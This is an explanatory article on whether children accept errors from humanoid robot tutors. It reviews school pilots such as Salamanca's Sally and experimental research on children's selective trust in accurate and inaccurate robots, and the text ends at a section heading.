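# Children's trust in humanoid robot tutors and whether pupils accept their errors

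## Robot tutors in schools and what it means to accept their errors

A robot tutor is a machine with a body that talks with pupils about their schoolwork. In earlier research, most robot tutors spoke lines that a person had written beforehand. Builders now connect them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which compose a new reply to whatever a child says. These models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with no sign of doubt, and a robot that uses one will pass those falsehoods on to pupils. Researchers disagree about whether children are more likely to believe a falsehood from a robot with a face and gestures than the same words from a laptop or loudspeaker.

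### The Salamanca purchase

In June 2026 the school board in Salamanca, a small city on the Seneca Nation's reservation in western New York, agreed to buy a humanoid robot for its high school. The $57,590 contract covered a seated robot named Sally, with silicone skin and a moving face and upper body, and an avatar of the same character that students could talk to on their laptops (Manno, 2026, *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid*). Students helped choose the robot's looks (Gould, 2026, *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union*). The district planned to use Sally first in its AI and robotics courses. Its superintendent, Mark Beehler, told Marcelo (2026, *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher*) that a student who did not know what an Arduino board is (a small programmable circuit board for beginners)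 could, for example, ask Sally to explain it.

The district announced the pilot on July 10 and put it on hold on July 24. Parents and teachers had asked what would happen to students' personal information. The state teachers' union objected to the maker, Realbotix, because a sister company holds a stake in a manufacturer of sex dolls. Betty Rosa, the state education commissioner, raised the issue of the robot's teaching role because the district had assured her staff that Sally would not deliver classroom instruction, but a presentation to the school board had described a "tutoring platform". Gould reported that Rosa's department would watch for legal, instructional, safety and privacy problems, and for "unforeseen consequences". The district's statement, quoted in Manno's (2026) *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny*, attributed the pause only to the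 need for stronger data privacy agreements and further talks with the community. Five days later, a state senator introduced a bill that would require every district to forbid AI-enabled humanoid robots "in an instructional capacity", according to the summary published by the New York State Senate (2026).

Wrong answers came up only in passing. One resident complained on Facebook that AI gets things wrong all the time. In NYSUT's *Letter to Commissioner Betty A. Rosa* (2026), the union asked whether the district, the company or the robot would be accountable if Sally were to "hallucinate" (the usual word for a language model making things up) or give a student wrong information. In *I Interviewed Realbotix's AI Teaching Assistant. Here's What Happened* (2026), Manno described asking the avatar to do her homework, to say whether boys or girls are better at mathematics, and to advise her about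 a bully, but she described no check of its facts. In the published exchanges, nobody asked how often Sally would be wrong or whether a student would notice.

Beehler denied that accuracy was much of a problem. In Realbotix's press release, he said that the software "removes the risk of exposure to inappropriate, inaccurate, or biased information". He told Manno that the company had trained the robot and avatar to reply "I don't know" when they might otherwise make something up. District officials said that Sally held only approved curriculum, teaching strategies and local history, according to The Post-Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026). Marcelo reported their assurance that it could not search the public internet or draw answers from "unvetted generative AI services".

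The word "unvetted" excludes outside chatbots that nobody at the district has approved, but it still allows a generative model that somebody there has approved. Realbotix's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, said that students could have the avatar write lessons on topics that interest them, comment on photographs of homework and translate in real time between more than 100 languages. These functions make it likely that Sally is a language-model tutor, but this is unconfirmed because reports on the purchase do not name the model. Approved sources would improve accuracy but not guarantee it, because a model can misstate a correct page. Training the tutor to say "I don't know" helps only when the system detects that it lacks an answer.

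The plans for judging the pilot would not have shown whether students accepted the robot's errors. Beehler intended to rely mainly on qualitative feedback from students and teachers, while Realbotix listed engagement, mastery of concepts and savings in teachers' time. Scores on a mastery test might fall if students absorbed errors, but nobody could tell from a low score alone where the mistakes came from.

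### Robots in other schools

Altus Schools, a charter chain in San Diego, paid $500,000 for two Ameca robots, grey-faced humanoids made by the British firm Engineered Arts. Both run on ChatGPT. In June 2026, a reporter for Voice of San Diego watched one of them play the inventor Nikola Tesla in a lesson with two middle-school pupils. The robot interrupted the first question, the pupils interrupted its replies, and each interruption caused another pause. It also talked too fast for them to take notes, so they had it repeat its introduction three more times while they wrote.

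The pupils were taking notes as the robot, speaking as Tesla, claimed credit for "inventing the alternating current AC electrical system". Engineers were already running commercial alternating-current systems before Tesla received his main patents in 1888, which covered a motor and a particular way of distributing power. The claim is a common, mild simplification, and the reporter didn't mention anyone questioning it. Cathryn Rambo, the dean who ran the session, ended by reminding the pupils to always fact-check the robot. Altus hopes that pupils who have worked with the robot will eventually get higher test scores.

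The label "robot teacher" fits less well elsewhere. According to News On Japan's *Humanoid Robot Brings AI Into the Classroom*, second-year students at a high school in Mishima, Japan, met a ChatGPT-equipped humanoid called Miroki on September 11, 2026. The robot was the topic of the lesson, which was about how people and AI might live together, and the students tested its conversation with questions such as whether there was someone it liked. In Italy, a primary school is bringing in humanoid robots, including one that acts as the teacher's "assistant" and does not read children's emotions, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *I robot umanoidi entrano in una scuola primaria* (November 28, 2026). Whether that assistant uses a language model is unconfirmed. Two of these four cases certainly involve a language model, and of those two, only the San Diego robots teach.

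### From a child's question to a spoken answer

A robot of this kind runs a chain of separate programs. The first uses sound from the microphones to detect when a child starts and finishes speaking. Children pause in the middle of sentences, and if the program mistakes a pause for the end, the robot starts talking too soon. This may be why the robot cut off the question from the girl in San Diego.

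A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. If it gets a word wrong, the language model may correctly answer a question the child never asked. Another program adds standing instructions about the character to play and the subjects to avoid, the conversation so far and, in many systems, passages found by searching the curriculum. From all this text, the language model produces a reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of what came before. This process doesn't check the finished reply against the facts. Designers can add a check afterwards, and many add filters, but these usually look for dangerous subjects rather than mistakes. At Salamanca, the system was to alert school administrators to mentions of suicide or self-harm.

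Once the reply has been generated, a speech synthesiser reads it aloud while other software moves the robot's lips, eyes, head and arms in time with the words. Unless the designers have arranged otherwise, the robot delivers a false sentence with the same steady voice and gestures as a true one. A human teacher who is guessing tends to slow down, look away or say so, and children can use those signs to judge the answer.

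Because the robot's body is only the last step in delivering a reply, the same words can instead go to a face on a laptop or a plain loudspeaker. Researchers can also replace the language model with a prepared script, which lets them choose exactly which answers will be wrong.

### Trust and overtrust

A child can trust a robot in two ways. Competency trust is reliance on an informant's knowledge or skill, as when a pupil believes that Sally knows about circuit boards. Social trust is the belief that an informant means well and keeps its word, so that a pupil might tell the robot a secret or feel bad about contradicting it. A child can have one without the other, so a pupil who finds a robot creepy may still copy down what it says about Tesla. When Altus asks its pupils for three words to describe their robot, the most common is "creepy", though some pupils stop using the word after a session.

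Kiguel described a student giving Sally an identification number and the robot offering to pick up yesterday's conversation. This design choice could plausibly build social trust, because an acquaintance would behave the same way, but it wouldn't make the robot's answers more accurate. The Altus robots, by contrast, lose their memory after every interaction.

Overtrust means relying on a source more than its accuracy warrants. If a tutor is right 99 times in 100, a pupil with no other information can reasonably believe the one wrong answer, as they might with a good textbook. There is stronger evidence of overtrust when a pupil abandons better evidence, such as a correct result already worked out on paper, because the robot disagrees, or relies just as heavily on a tutor after it has been wrong several times. Researchers therefore cannot establish overtrust by counting false beliefs unless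 they also know how accurate the tutor is and what other information the pupil had.

### What a pupil can do with a wrong answer

In Beehler's example, a student asks a robot what voltage a digital output pin on an Arduino Uno board supplies, and the robot answers 12 volts instead of the correct 5.

If a robot tutor wrongly says "12 volts", a student may not notice, because she does not know the correct figure or is only half listening, and she may forget the number. She may notice but say nothing, because she is shy or sees no point in correcting a machine. She may repeat "12 volts" when the robot or the teacher asks her, without believing it, because it is clearly the expected answer. Psychologists call this conformity, which means changing one's stated answer to match others, whether or not one believes it. Or she may believe the figure, remember it, and choose the wrong resistor the next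 week.

These cases can look much alike while the robot is in the room, because the student doesn't object in any of them. The differences show when somebody asks her again later, in private and with the robot gone.

| What the student does | Her answer during the lesson | Her answer later, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to notice | None, or whatever she already thought | Whatever she already thought, or a guess |
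| Notices and says nothing | None, or 5 volts in her own notes | 5 volts |
| Repeats it without believing it | 12 volts | 5 volts |
| Believes and remembers it | 12 volts | 12 volts |

One kind of acceptance can lead to another. A student who copies a figure into her notes without thinking about it may come to believe it when she studies from them, which is one reason the dutiful note-taking in San Diego is interesting.

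Error acceptance, in which a pupil adopts a wrong answer given by the tutor, can thus mean two things depending on when the pupil is questioned. Recording what children say in front of the robot counts those who merely go along with it together with those who believe it (the last two rows of the table). Testing them afterwards in private comes closer to counting only those who believe it. This matters in practice because a child who merely goes along with a robot may need permission to disagree, whereas a child who believes it needs the right answer. The two kinds of trust may also have different effects here, since competency trust gives pupils a reason to believe the robot, while social trust gives them a reason not to argue with it.

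### Comparing a robot with a screen or a voice

The error acceptance rate is the number of wrong answers that pupils adopt divided by the number that the tutor gives them. On its own, a high rate with a robot says little about robots. Pupils might accept the same errors from a laptop. What a school needs, if it is deciding whether to put a body on its tutoring software, is a subtraction:

*effect of the body = error acceptance rate with the robot − error acceptance rate with a screen or voice giving the same words*

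If pupils accept 40 of every 100 wrong answers from a robot and 30 of every 100 from a laptop, the robot's body adds 10 percentage points to the acceptance rate. If both figures are 40, the body adds nothing, but pupils still accept two in five of the robot tutor's mistakes. The effect could also be negative if something about the robot makes children wary.

The words have to be the same because a live language model will phrase things differently for each child and make different mistakes, some much easier to believe than others. Researchers avoid this by using planted errors, which are wrong answers they make the tutor give on purpose. They also need to assign pupils randomly to the robot or the screen. Some students would have said 12 volts without any help, and random assignment spreads them about evenly between the groups, so the subtraction removes their effect.

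The choice of comparison matters as much, because each alternative removes different features of the robot. A loudspeaker keeps the voice but removes everything visible, an avatar on a laptop keeps a face but removes the physical presence, and printed text removes the voice as well. If pupils accept more errors from a robot than from text, the cause could therefore be speech rather than the robot's body. Studies also need to record how often pupils accept correct answers, since a robot that made children more willing to accept everything would raise both rates. A school might judge that differently from a robot that raised only the acceptance of errors.

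Salamanca's contract would have supplied most of the equipment needed to compare a robot tutor with an on-screen one. It paired a robot with a laptop avatar of the same character, and Realbotix had trained both on the same curriculum. Neither the district nor the company announced any plan to compare them.

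## Three views on whether a robot's body makes its errors more believable

Researchers have reason to disagree about whether pupils will accept more errors from a robot tutor than from the same tutor on a screen. On the embodiment view, they will, because a humanlike body in the room is itself persuasive. On the vigilance view, children monitor their informants and will trust any machine less once it errs, with or without a body. On the track-record view, pupils believe a tutor that has been right before, does a teacher's job and explains itself fluently, all of which a laptop can do as well as a robot. Much of the psychology behind these views concerns human speakers, so researchers also dispute how far it applies to machines.

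### The embodiment view

The argument that a body makes a robot's errors more believable starts from anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as knowledge or intentions to nonhuman things. If children treat a robot as having a mind, its presence and gaze can put social pressure on them, as a person's would. They may then believe what it tells them, or at least hesitate to contradict it.

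*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) offers a theory of why people anthropomorphize some things and not others. People know far more about being human than about being a robot, so they reason about a robot from what they know of people if something about it brings that knowledge to mind. They do so more when they want to understand and predict what it will do (effectance motivation) and when they lack company (sociality motivation). A classroom robot could encourage this in all three ways. It has a face, a child has to work out when it will speak and what response it requires, and a child with few friends may welcome its attention.

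Experiments cited in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) suggest that a humanlike shape, a voice and gestures can each lead people to anthropomorphize robots. Young children seem especially likely to do so. *Honest machines?* (2024), a review of how children and adults trust technology, cites work by Manzi and colleagues in which five-year-olds anthropomorphized robots more than seven- and nine-year-olds did. The review also cites evidence of social pressure. Itakura and colleagues found that two-year-olds completed an action that a robot had tried and failed to finish, but only if the robot had made eye contact with them. In an experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, children aged seven to nine conformed to a group of small humanoid robots, while adults resisted.

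It is harder to show that seeing a mind in a robot leads children to believe what it says. Brink and Wellman found that three-year-olds trusted a robot's information more when it appeared to have agency. Van Straten and colleagues had a robot tell children aged eight to ten that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. The children then trusted it less, partly because they anthropomorphized it less. But *Honest machines?* also describes how children see less of a mind in machines as they grow older, yet rely on them more for facts. Children's belief therefore cannot depend only on how much of a mind they see.

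The theory of anthropomorphism also gives less support than it seems to for the importance of a physical body. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, eyes or a voice can be enough to make people think of a human, and *Anthropomorphizing Technology* (2021) applies the theory to children's use of voice assistants, which have no face or limbs. A talking avatar on a laptop should therefore prompt much the same response as a robot, and the robot would be more persuasive only if its physical presence added something further.

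### The emergency-robot study

The best-known evidence that people overtrust a robot in the room comes from adults. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each of 26 volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. Half of them saw it perform badly. In some cases it led people into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, all 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit at the back of the building instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had come in by.

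In smaller follow-ups, the researchers made the failures more obvious. An experimenter told some participants that the robot had broken down, and in one version the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, later set off a smoke alarm without warning in an experiment with 112 people. About 95% followed the robot to a farther, less familiar exit.

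These results show that people can follow a robot despite its recent failure, but not that they do so because of its body, since no group in the original experiment received the same directions from a screen or a loudspeaker. Robinette and colleagues suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" to people under time pressure. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side identified it as a guide, so its role could explain the results at least as well as its body. Pupils doing mathematics also have more time to think than people responding to smoke.

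### The vigilance view

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued on evolutionary grounds that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. People gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers can sometimes gain by misleading. If listeners believed everything, the harm from deception could cancel the benefit of listening. Since people go on listening, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) defended the further claim that speakers are honest largely because their listeners check what they say.

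Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but also watch, mostly unconsciously, for anyone who isn't looking where they are going.

A listener can check a statement's source or its content. Checking the source means judging whether the speaker is competent and means well. Checking the content is partly automatic, because a listener recalls related beliefs to understand a statement and so notices if it contradicts one of them. If she has little trust in the source, she can reject the statement. If the source seems authoritative and her own belief was only a hunch, she can correct the belief. If she is confident in both the source and her belief, she has to lower her confidence in one of them, which typically takes a conscious decision.

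Sperber and colleagues cite findings that infants of 16 months notice when someone misuses a familiar word, that two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false, and that children become much more selective in their trust at about four. Research summarised in *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants* (2015) found that children give more weight to an informant's past reliability than to cues such as age and accent. If children judge robots the same way, a robot's face and gestures should have little effect on a child's trust once the child has noticed it make a mistake.

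Sperber and colleagues consider deception a greater danger to listeners than incompetence, but this part of their theory is hard to apply to robots. A robot tutor that misstates a fact usually has no motive to deceive, so a child who is alert to bad intentions may find nothing suspicious.

Other psychologists think that people believe first and check later, if at all. Gilbert and colleagues showed adults sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and signaled after each one whether it was true or false. When the researchers distracted participants during the signal, the participants later tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had accepted each one on reading it. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care about these sentences. Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if they were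 false, such as a claim that a man is a good father, and did not find that people accepted them automatically.

The evidence for default trust is stronger in very young children. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal, Croft and colleagues, 2010), an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups, then either told a three-year-old that it was under the other cup or silently placed an arrow on that cup. Over eight rounds, children who saw the arrow soon learned to look under the cup without it. Of the 16 who heard the false statement, nine never found a sticker, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They’re Told*. Jaswal called the bias a useful short cut that saves children from evaluating everything they hear, since parents mostly tell them what they believe to be true. In Jaswal's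 *Believing what you’re told* (2010), children aged two and a half repeatedly trusted statements that conflicted with something they had just seen.

A child may be both vigilant and trusting by default. *Epistemology for Beginners* (2015) proposes that young children can treat a statement as false but sometimes fail to because they are trusting. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (2019) offers another reading of the contrast between speech and arrows, in which children misled by the arrow might have kept trusting the adult and blamed their own misunderstanding of the arrow. In any case, a bias in three-year-olds is weak evidence about the teenagers in Salamanca.

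A second experiment by Jaswal and colleagues gives some support to the embodiment view. Three-year-olds who could both see and hear a deceptive speaker were more likely to be wrong than those who could only hear her. However, the speaker was a person and the comparison was with a voice alone, so the result can't show whether children would believe a robot more than a face on a laptop.

### The track-record view

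Pupils who cannot check an answer can still rely on the tutor's record of correct answers, and a good record is equally informative whether the tutor is a robot or a laptop.

In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) studied how trust builds up in 94 Italian children aged three to nine. Each child played a guessing game with either an adult or NAO, a small humanoid robot. Another adult hid a doll under one of two boxes, and the partner guessed first. In the opening phase, the partner always guessed correctly, and the researchers counted the rounds before the child copied the partner three times in a row. Children attributed fewer mental states to NAO than to the adult on a 25-question scale, but overall they came to trust the two in much the same way. Three-year-olds tended to trust the adult more, while seven-year-olds tended to trust the robot more.

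This result separates children's trust in a partner from whether they think it has a mind, which is hard for the embodiment view to explain. Both partners had bodies, so the result doesn't show that a body is unimportant. The children also didn't themselves know where the doll was, so the opening phase could not test whether they would trust a partner with a good record over something they had learned.

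*Honest machines?* reviews evidence that children trust machines without bodies. Noles and colleagues found that five-year-olds, like adults, preferred a search engine to a person as an informant, while four-year-olds mainly asked the person. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found that seven- and eight-year-olds turned to a voice assistant for facts more than four- and five-year-olds did. The informant's role may matter too, since seven- and eight-year-olds in a study by Wang and colleagues preferred a teacher to the internet, although adults preferred the internet. A school that introduces a machine as a tutor may give it some of a teacher's standing, and could do so as easily with a laptop as with a robot.

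A fluent explanation can also persuade through its reasoning. Sperber and colleagues describe a speaker who expects doubt and therefore offers premises that the listener already accepts, or will accept on trust, and that lead to the disputed conclusion. The listener can then believe the conclusion because it seems to follow, whatever she thinks of the speaker. Good teaching often works this way, but a pupil who cannot see which premise is false can end up accepting an error. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that explanations from language models can be both misleading and convincing.

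Persuasion researchers distinguish this central route, which depends on detailed reasoning, from a peripheral route, which depends on cues such as authority or likeability. A robot's body would belong to the peripheral route. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) used the distinction in *Sense and Sensibility*, a study of a talking robot head that argued for its answers about electric circuits. High-school students gave way to the robot in 117 of 139 disagreements. Every student interacted with the robot, so its arguments and its face may both have influenced them.

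### When the robot says that 10 times 3 is 13

Suppose a robot has helped a pupil with ten hard problems and then says that 10 times 3 is 13. She trusts the robot but is also confident that the answer is 30, so she has to doubt one or the other. The three views imply different outcomes, and comparing the robot with a laptop that gives the same answers would help to distinguish between them.

| View | Her reply to "13" | If a laptop had said it | The next hard problem |
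|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | She may go along with 13, or stay silent | She would be readier to object | She relies on the robot more than she would on the laptop |
| Vigilance | She says 30 | The same | She doubts or checks the answer |
| Track record | She says 30 but looks for an excuse for the tutor | The same | She still relies on the answer |

On the embodiment view, a pupil could agree with the robot that the answer is 13 without believing it. Children sometimes endorse claims that they know are false. In *The Quest for Truth* (2025), some children had tested an experimenter's surprising claim and knew it was wrong. Between 29% and 43% of them, depending on the experimenter, still endorsed it. A pupil could do the same with a robot that is looking at her and waiting for a reply.

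On the vigilance view, the slip should greatly reduce the pupil's trust in the robot, because a person who cannot multiply 10 by 3 is unlikely to be good at harder mathematics. That inference may be less sound for a language model, which can get easy problems wrong and harder ones right. A pupil who kept count would have seen ten right answers out of eleven, or 91%, and might reasonably keep trusting the robot. She could also suppose that the robot misheard her, since 10 plus 3 is 13, and so reject the answer without losing any trust in the tutor.

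Whichever view is right, few pupils who know their tables will come to believe that the answer is 13. The eleventh hard problem is a better test of the three views, because a pupil cannot check that answer from memory.

### Where the views part

The views differ most directly on whether errors destroy trust. The emergency experiment suggests that they need not, but simulated evacuations gave a different result. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) reports that 75% of remote participants followed a robot that offered to lead them to an exit, but 60% did so if it had made a mistake earlier. When participants also saw a crowd running the other way, the figures were 45% and less than 12%. The earlier mistake therefore reduced the share who followed the robot by 15 percentage points on its own and by more than 30 when the crowd went the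 other way. If pupils behave similarly, a robot's mistake might do little to their trust until a classmate or a textbook contradicts the robot.

The three views also differ over whether knowledge protects a pupil from accepting a robot's errors. On the vigilance view it should, if she holds the relevant belief firmly and recalls it as she listens. A half-remembered rule about circuits protects her much less than a multiplication table, and a fluent explanation may lead her to abandon the rule. Even a pupil with firm knowledge may agree aloud with the robot if the social pressure from it is strong.

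Only the embodiment view implies that pupils will accept errors more often from a robot than from a screen. Wagner reports little difference between virtual, remote and physically present robots, but those experiments examined how well people understood a robot's directions, and a pupil can understand a wrong answer without accepting it.

Finally, a pupil's trust depends heavily on how rare and how visible the errors are, because only the mistakes she notices can lower her opinion of the tutor. If a tutor gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and she notices one of them, it will seem to her to be 99% accurate. Even a vigilant pupil would then have good reason to keep trusting it, and she may have accepted some of the four mistakes she missed.

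## Whether children stop trusting a robot that makes mistakes

Children can lose trust in a robot only over mistakes they notice, so psychologists test them with obvious ones, such as calling a cup a dog. The results mostly support the vigilance view. By about the age of five, children prefer to learn from a robot that has been right and become reluctant to believe one that has been obviously wrong. But a language-model tutor makes mistakes about material pupils are still learning, which they may not notice, so these experiments are only an indirect guide to classrooms.

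### The selective-trust experiment

Psychologists call a preference for sources that have been accurate *selective trust*. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* describes a classic test of it, which Koenig and colleagues published in 2004. A child watches two speakers name objects she already knows, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. One speaker then calls an object she has never seen a "toma", and the other calls it a "mido". When the experimenter asks which it is, children consistently choose the accurate speaker's word.

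Because the words are invented, the child can't know the answer and can rely only on how the speakers performed earlier. Many researchers also ask her which speaker she would like to ask about the new object, before either has named it.

A child who picks the accurate speaker's word over another speaker's is showing a preference, and she might have believed the other speaker if she had heard no one else. Some researchers therefore show each child a single speaker and record whether she accepts the word it gives for the new object, which is closer to the situation of a pupil with one tutor.

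### Accurate and inaccurate robots

Brink and Wellman ran the two-speaker version with robots (Young, 2020, *What makes a good robot teacher?*). Sixty three-year-olds watched videos of a woman sitting between two Nao robots, one purple and one orange. One robot correctly named things such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear, while the other got every name wrong. When the robots then gave different made-up names to unfamiliar objects, the children tended to believe the one that had been accurate.

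The children were also asked about the robots' minds, and those who believed more strongly that the robots could think and make decisions were more likely to favour the accurate one. Brink and Wellman (2018) had reported this result in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*. It complicates the embodiment view, because the children who saw more of a mind in the robots were more selective in their trust rather than more willing to believe anything. Perhaps a child who thinks that a robot has knowledge can also take its errors as a sign of ignorance.

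In a second study, another 47 three-year-olds saw two machines that spoke in the same robotic voice when a hand pulled a string. The children could tell which machine had been accurate but did not consistently believe it over the other. According to Young, the researchers concluded that belief in a robot's agency seems critical to whether young children trust it. But the machines also lacked faces and did not interact with the woman, so any of these differences could explain the result. *The Minds That Matter* varied the belief itself by describing humanoid robots as having a mind, a heart or a body. Participants judged all three to be better informants than a control robot.

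Only one of the robot experiments described here put the robots in the room with the child. In *What? That's Not a Chair!*, Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019) placed two identical Nao robots on a table at a daycare centre in Winnipeg. An assistant controlled the robots, using a script of right and wrong names for objects that was hidden from the children. Seventeen children aged three to five completed the session. The two robots then used the same invented word, such as "ferber", for different unfamiliar objects, and the experimenter asked the child for the ferber. Children handed over the accurate robot's object 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

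The effect did not appear in two other tasks. In a harder one, both robots called their objects a "gilly" and the experimenter asked for a "cheena". A child who believed the accurate robot about the gilly should have chosen the other robot's object, but the children showed no reliable preference. In the other, the robots gave conflicting instructions about where to put a basket of toys. In both rounds, more children obeyed the robot that had been wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect may be fragile, or the experiment may have had too few children to detect it. It is also possible that a child will doubt the names a robot gives things and still follow its instructions.

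### Robots compared with people

Li and Yow (2024) used the single-speaker version with 120 children aged three to five in Singapore, in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*. Each child watched either a Nao or a woman name familiar objects, all correctly or all incorrectly, and then heard the same speaker name new ones. Both speakers appeared on pre-recorded video, according to *Robots or humans who do kids really trust* (2024). The woman matched her movements to the robot's. According to the university's *Robots vs. humans*, an experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions so that the child would not feel pressed to agree with the speaker. This precaution makes conformity less likely, but it also removes some of the social pressure that the embodiment view relies on.

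Children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman, but their reactions to errors depended on age. The older half of the children, those above about four and a half, distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate woman about equally. The younger half trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate woman. Li and Yow suggested in an earlier summary of the experiment, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, that preschoolers, who generally believe what people tell them, may not believe robots as readily.

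If that is right, very young children find a robot's errors easier to reject than a person's. But Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, before chatbots became common. According to the university's release, children with more experience of smart machines may come to see robots as reliable sources, so repeating the experiment today might give a different result.

At Concordia University in Montreal, Baumann, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and a colleague tested whether children would rather learn from an accurate robot or an inaccurate human. Three- and five-year-olds watched a video over Zoom in which a Nao robot named familiar objects correctly, while the young woman beside it called a car a book and a ball a shoe. The robot and the woman then gave different invented names to things such as a roll of twine. The five-year-olds were much more likely to choose the robot's word, and the three-year-olds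 showed no preference, according to Concordia's *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human* (2023).

The three-year-olds may have seemed indifferent because their preference for the accurate speaker and their preference for the human cancelled out. When Brink and Wellman gave three-year-olds no human speaker to choose, the children did favour the accurate robot. The same team's *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024) fits this reading. A robot pointed at a toy in a transparent box, while a person pointed at an empty one. When the boxes were opaque, three-year-olds preferred to ask the robot for help, but they did not follow its pointing more than the person's. They had apparently noticed that the robot was the competent one but did not rely on this when deciding what to believe.

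The team also repeated the naming experiment with Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck, and got similar results, which suggests that Nao's humanlike shape did not make it much more persuasive. By five, the children knew that both robots had mechanical insides but still preferred the accurate robot's words. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), a conference abstract, reports the same age difference in two further studies where the informants did not speak. Three-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human, while five-year-olds sided with accurate robots that showed minimal signs of agency.

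Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) found that children had a general bias towards the robot in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* They showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a human. In one group both speakers were reliable, in another only the robot was, and in the third only the human was. The children preferred the reliable speaker's names for new objects, but leaned towards the robot when both were reliable. No group saw two unreliable speakers, so the experiment can't show whether children would forgive a robot's errors more readily than a person's.

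When also asked whom they would choose as a friend or a teacher and whom they would tell a secret, the children favoured the robot. They tended to say that an unreliable human did things on purpose, but not an unreliable robot. Stower and colleagues infer that a mistake does not necessarily reduce children's wish to interact with a robot, which suggests that a robot can lose competency trust while keeping social trust. A pupil could therefore still like a robot tutor after starting to doubt its answers.

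These experiments differ on which children prefer robots to people. In Singapore, the younger children judged the robot more harshly, but Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that Stower's younger children preferred the robot more strongly than the older ones did. In Di Dio and colleagues' guessing game, the youngest children tended to prefer the human, as in Singapore. The tasks differed, and the children's experience with robots may have too. Dolan notes that novelty could also have helped the robot in Stower's videos. The findings agree more closely that by about age five, children give more weight to a speaker's accuracy than to whether it is human.

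### Four right answers, then four wrong ones

In most selective-trust experiments, a speaker is either always right or always wrong about familiar things. A tutor is more likely to build a good record and then make a mistake. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, studied this pattern with 168 children aged four to seven and, separately, 168 adults.

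Each participant played eight rounds of an online word game with a partner on video, either a Nao robot or a young woman. In each round, the screen showed an unfamiliar object and three invented names for it. The partner chose first ("I think it is a lorp"), an arrow marked that choice, and the participant then picked a name. A bell or buzzer immediately signaled whether the participant was right, and the feedback also covered the partner's choice. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

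After each error, the partner reacted in one of three ways, depending on the participant's group. Some partners shook their heads and said "oops I made a mistake". Others did the same and added "I am so sorry". The uncooperative partners pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". Each combination of partner and reaction had 28 children and 28 adults.

The table gives the share of participants who chose the partner's name. Where it shows a range, the share varied between groups. Random choice among three names would give 33%.

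| Round | Errors the participant had seen | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, and no right answers yet | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 2 to 5 | None | 68–100% | 87–100% |
| 6 | One | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | Two | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | Three | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most children trusted the partner before they knew anything about it, and a majority still did after its first error, but their trust fell sharply after the second. By the last round, most groups of children chose the name the partner gave no more often than chance. In the last two rows, the figures are lowest for children whose human partner had misled them on purpose. Children lost trust faster in an uncooperative partner than in one that admitted a mistake, but the adults did not make this distinction.

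Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no significant difference overall, for children or adults. Children who thought the robot knew the answers to a lot of questions trusted it more, but those who thought it could think or tell good from bad did not. This conflicts with Brink and Wellman's result and fits the track-record view better, since a child can think a robot knows a lot without thinking it has much of a mind.

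Older children were warier than younger ones throughout the game, even while the partner was right. After a single error without an apology, they were less likely than younger children to follow the partner. The share of rounds in which participants followed the partner fell by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds between the accurate and inaccurate parts of the game, but by only 33 points among adults. The drop among four- and five-year-olds did not differ significantly from that in either group. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have just started formal schooling take a word game more seriously as a test of learning, and that adults have learned that people and machines are rarely wrong every time.

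#### The robot's apology

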